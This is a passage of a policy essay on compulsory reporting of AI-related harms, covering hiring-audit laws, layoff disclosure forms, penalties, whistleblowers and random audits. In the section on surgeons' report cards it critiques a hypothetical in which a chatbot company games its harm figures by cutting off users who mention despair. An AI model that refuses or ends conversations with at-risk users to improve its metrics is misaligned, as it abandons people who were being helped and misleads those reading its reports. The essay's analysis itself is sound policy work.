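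Staying silent could easily cost a company less than reporting. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.74 would be useful evidence for the plaintiffs. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal agency has offered employers a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability for what an audit reveals.

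Enforcement didn't change that calculation. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The city reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

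All 32 companies had published an audit, so an employer could avoid this review by not publishing one. The city agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to create a process for finding violators without a complaint, citing limited resources.

A law on AI harm could avoid the worst of this by having the regulator publish a list of the companies that must report, as the road-safety agency does for crash reports. A company that thought it was exempt would have to say so in a signed statement with its reasons. Companies then couldn't decide in private whether the law covered them, and everyone could see whose report was missing.

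### The box for layoffs due to AI

New York State tried a simpler approach. Its WARN Act requires large employers to warn the state before mass layoffs. Since March 2025, the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology.

No employer is known to have ticked the AI box on New York's layoff notices. The fullest count, in GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*, covers nearly the first year, when 162 employers filed more than 750 notices affecting almost 28,300 workers. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported no notice that cited AI on 3 December 2026, but gave no newer total. Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all talked about adopting AI tools, were among the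 employers that filed notices and left the box empty, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) explains two ways to read the zero. AI may not have caused mass layoffs in New York. Employers gave other reasons on the form, such as a lost contract, a bankruptcy or a move, and many of these are surely true. If AI mostly reduces hiring, as some economists think, a form about layoffs would miss its effect anyway.

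The other reading is that employers aren't admitting automation's role in layoffs. The state never amended the WARN Act itself, so a lawyer could reasonably tell a client that the question about automation is optional. It is also unclear what counts as automation, and some employers may think the box is only for layoffs with no other cause. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) named employers' reluctance as an obstacle before the box existed.

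Under-reporting better explains most of the gap. Employers across the country have been willing to blame AI in other announcements. Giella quotes figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that attribute 142,393 of the job cuts announced this year, or 21%, to AI. New York received most of the notices in the count in 2025, when AI's national share was only about 5%, so that year is a fairer comparison. At that rate, New York should have had around 1,400 layoffs attributed to AI. The estimate is crude, since New York's industries differ from the country's and executives may exaggerate AI's role to impress investors. But the box covers any automation that contributed to layoffs, even a warehouse conveyor, and it is hard to believe that automation contributed in none of 750 cases.

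Employers can also leave the box empty at little risk, because an empty box isn't a clear statement and it would be difficult to prove that they lied. A better form would require a yes or a no, with a short explanation and an executive's signature. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, said "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" and expects little from it until the state issues clear guidance.

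California has gone further by putting the duty into law. SB 951, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. According to Giella, it takes effect in July 2027, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. But the law leaves existing penalties unchanged, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a note by the law firm Littler, and the employer still decides what caused the layoff. New York's unsigned AI Labor Information Act would have employers report more detail, including the working hours lost to AI, according to the New York State Senate. But employers that won't tick a box would have no more reason to report those details honestly.

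### Promises to the White House

Because compulsory reports can produce so little, a government might rely on companies' goodwill instead. In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and studying risks to society. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

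The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed a year after the first companies. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might protect its model weights very well but, perhaps sensibly, not disclose how. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues regard this as the main flaw in the commitments, because nobody can tell whether a company that published nothing kept its promises.

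Comparing the 53% with the 5% of employers who posted hiring audits also doesn't show that promises work better than law. The White House signatories had volunteered, and all of them developed or sold AI, while an unknown share of the New York employers used no covered tool. In both studies, outsiders couldn't tell why a company had disclosed nothing. A legal duty removes that problem only if it is clear who has to report and what a complete report contains.

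### What heart surgeons did about their report cards

A company can also report accurately and improve its figures in a way that hurts people. The classic evidence comes from New York and Pennsylvania, which in the early 1990s began to publish each hospital's and surgeon's death rates for coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. But a surgeon can see that a patient is frail in ways the records don't capture, and turning that patient away improves the surgeon's published rate.

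*Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove and colleagues, tested whether this happened. The study used the records of elderly patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance program, from 1987 to 1994, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes elsewhere. After the report cards came out, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients than before. The number of operations rose, mostly because more healthy patients had them. Some very ill patients benefited because they were more likely to go to hospitals suited to difficult cases. On balance, though, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. The study covers only the first few years, and hospitals may have adapted later.

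A chatbot company can avoid difficult cases even more easily. Suppose 10,000 users of a service show signs of suicidal intent in a month. The chatbot gives 500 of them (5%) a dangerous reply and has a helpful conversation with 7,000. The company then programs the chatbot to end the conversation at the first mention of despair and display a hotline number. Dangerous replies fall to 50 (0.5%), and the company can truthfully report a tenfold improvement. Some users will call the hotline and be better off, but many others will lose a conversation that was helping them, and a few will move to a chatbot with no safeguards.

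Banning these users would improve the figures further, because they wouldn't be counted the next month. Users also learn to avoid words that end the conversation. A teenager who writes that she wants to "go to sleep for good" may trigger neither the cutoff nor the classifier, so the reported prevalence would fall even though her risk hadn't changed.

Dranove and colleagues could detect the harm because they looked at all the elderly patients with heart attacks, including those who never had an operation. A harm report needs a similar base:

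- The company should report how often the chatbot refused or ended a conversation with a user at risk, next to the rate of dangerous replies.
- Clinicians should grade those refusals too. Cutting off a man who has just described a plan to kill himself can be as dangerous as bad advice.
- Users whom the chatbot turned away, or whom the company banned, should stay in the count for that period.

None of this would reveal what happened to users who left. Crisis lines could help by asking callers, where appropriate, whether a chatbot had referred them or refused to talk to them.

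Pass marks encourage a different kind of gaming. In Gujarat, auditors invented pollution readings that clustered just under the limit, and *Null Compliance* raises the possibility that employers treat 0.8 the same way. If a law fined companies whose rate of dangerous replies exceeded 1%, many would probably report rates just below that. It would be safer at first to publish the rates without a pass mark, and to order repairs when an investigation finds a specific fault.

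### How large the fine has to be

The simplest remedy is to make false and missing reports expensive. A company that cares only about money will report honestly if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the regulator discovers a false report and proves it, *F* is the fine, and *G* is what the company gains by the falsehood. If hiding a bad figure keeps $20 million worth of customers and the chance of discovery is 10%, the fine has to exceed $200 million.

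A legislature would probably start from the existing American penalties, although they are for breaches of laws on catastrophic risk. The table applies each maximum penalty to a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue that leaves one false report uncorrected for 200 days.

| Law | Maximum fine | Fine in the example |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million |
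| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day | $200 million |
| EU, DSA | 6% of worldwide yearly turnover | $1.2 billion |

The state figures assume that one false report is one violation, while the federal figure assumes a separate violation for each day the report stays uncorrected. A reporting law should specify how to count violations. The state caps are far too low for a company of this size, which earns $1 million in less than half an hour. They would matter more to a company with $500 million in revenue, but $1 million is still a modest 0.2% of that.

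According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would fine a company up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order to restrict a dangerous model, and a willful violation would be a crime. That fine is ten times the maximum for a false report. The difference is understandable when a disaster is imminent, but officials would depend on the reports to know when an order is needed.

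Article 74 of the DSA sets a separate maximum fine of 1% of turnover for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information. In the example, that would be $200 million. Actual fines are usually much lower than the maximum and take a long time. The Commission imposed the first DSA fine in December 2025, two years after opening the case. It fined X €120 million, partly for defects in its advertising archive and for obstructing researchers' access to data.

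Very high fines can backfire by making companies report everything, as platforms do with borderline images. The fine should therefore depend on the type of failure. A company that files late should pay a small fine that grows daily, and a company that falsifies its figures should pay one in proportion to its revenue. A company that honestly reports a bad figure should not be fined. Otherwise the law would repeat the mistake of Local Law 144, under which a company could be worse off disclosing a bad result than disclosing nothing.

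### False statements and honest mistakes

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The FRONTIER Act would ban material misrepresentations in reports and opinions on independent verification. A general federal statute makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency about something material.

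These rules work well against a manager who changes 12% to 2%, but poorly against one who never tried to find out the figure. The managers in the Spanish example don't know about the 300 missing cases because they declined to pay for the classifier, so their report of 500 may be sincere. If a law punishes only statements that managers know are false, it gives them a reason not to find out.

The remedy is to make an executive certify the work behind the number as well as the number itself. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of American listed companies have had to certify their accounts and the controls behind them, and they can go to prison for knowingly signing a false certificate. For a harm report, the executive could certify that the company sampled all its main languages, told the auditor about every known gap in its classifiers, and recorded its reason whenever it rejected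 a proposal to fix a gap. The rejected Spanish proposal would then be on file, and an executive who signed without disclosing it would have made a statement that a prosecutor could prove false with that document alone.

The law should protect companies that make honest mistakes, because estimates of rare events will often be wrong. A company that finds an error, tells the regulator promptly and republishes the figure should not be fined the first time. The same should apply when a better classifier finds old cases that earlier reports missed, if the company explains how much of the increase in reported cases comes from better detection. This protection should cover only penalties for the report, not lawsuits over what the chatbot told a user.

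### Employees who know

If a company narrows its definition of suicidal intent, outsiders are unlikely to notice, but the data scientist who made the change could report it. Protecting that person from being fired makes discovery more likely, at little public cost.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and mainly when they disclose catastrophic risks. A clinician who labels conversations about self-harm would meet neither condition. The state's general labor law protects employees who tell the government about a suspected violation of the law, so making harm reports compulsory would give some protection to employees who report suspected violations of that requirement. That protection would not clearly cover the contractors who do much of the labeling, or staff in states with weaker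 laws, so a reporting law should explicitly protect both groups.

The law should also cancel any contract that stops people from talking to the regulator. In its exit documents, OpenAI used to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. It dropped the practice in May 2024, after Vox reported it. An engineer who stood to lose $3 million might well have kept quiet about a misleading statistic.

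Rewards for whistleblowers are more controversial. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. If it collected a $200 million fine, the whistleblower would receive at least $20 million, enough to replace the earnings from a career in AI. But an employee could also let an error grow before reporting it, in the hope of a larger reward. A legislature could reduce the reward for anyone who waited, but pay it in full to someone who first raised the problem inside the company and was ignored.

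### Random checks and a duty to search

The regulator can't count on whistleblowers coming forward, so it needs its own way of finding false reports. In Gujarat, surprise repeat measurements were part of the reform that made auditors honest. If a regulator picked two of 15 chatbot companies at random every quarter, each company would have about a 44% chance of being checked in a given year. If a check exposed four out of five false reports, the chance of discovering one would be about 35%, and the fine needed to outweigh a $20 million gain would drop from $200 million to roughly $57 million.

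Planting test conversations would be a good way to check a company's figures. Suppose clinicians write 200 conversations with clear signs of suicidal intent, and the regulator's staff hold them with the chatbot from ordinary-looking accounts. If the company has reported that its classifier catches 90% of such conversations, but the classifier flags only 120 of the 200, or 60%, the difference is too large to be due to chance. The invented conversations may not resemble real ones closely enough, so the regulator should investigate before imposing any fine. The law would also have to permit the fake accounts, which most companies' terms of service forbid.

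Checks can show that a company isn't looking for harms, but the law has to require it to look. American law on child abuse images expressly doesn't require companies to search for them. In 2023 Facebook sent the CyberTipline more than 17 million reports and Apple sent 267. These counts almost certainly don't reflect the true ratio of abuse on the two companies' services, because Apple searched less and the law required it to report only the abuse it knew about.

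A duty to search raises a constitutional problem in the United States. If the government makes a company search private messages, a court may treat the company as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches could then keep the results out of a criminal trial. This matters a great deal for child abuse images, where the aim is to convict people, but less for harm metrics, because the regulator needs totals rather than evidence against users. The risk would be smaller still if the law barred the police from using the samples except to prevent an imminent death.

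The law could require a company to draw a random sample of a minimum size each quarter, cover every language that more than, say, 2% of its users speak, and show that its classifier finds a minimum share of the regulator's labeled cases in each language. In the Spanish example, the company and its competitor would both have to build the better classifier, so neither would look worse for doing so. A duty to sample is also much less intrusive than a duty to find every case, which would push companies to scan all their users' conversations and keep records on the people they flagged.
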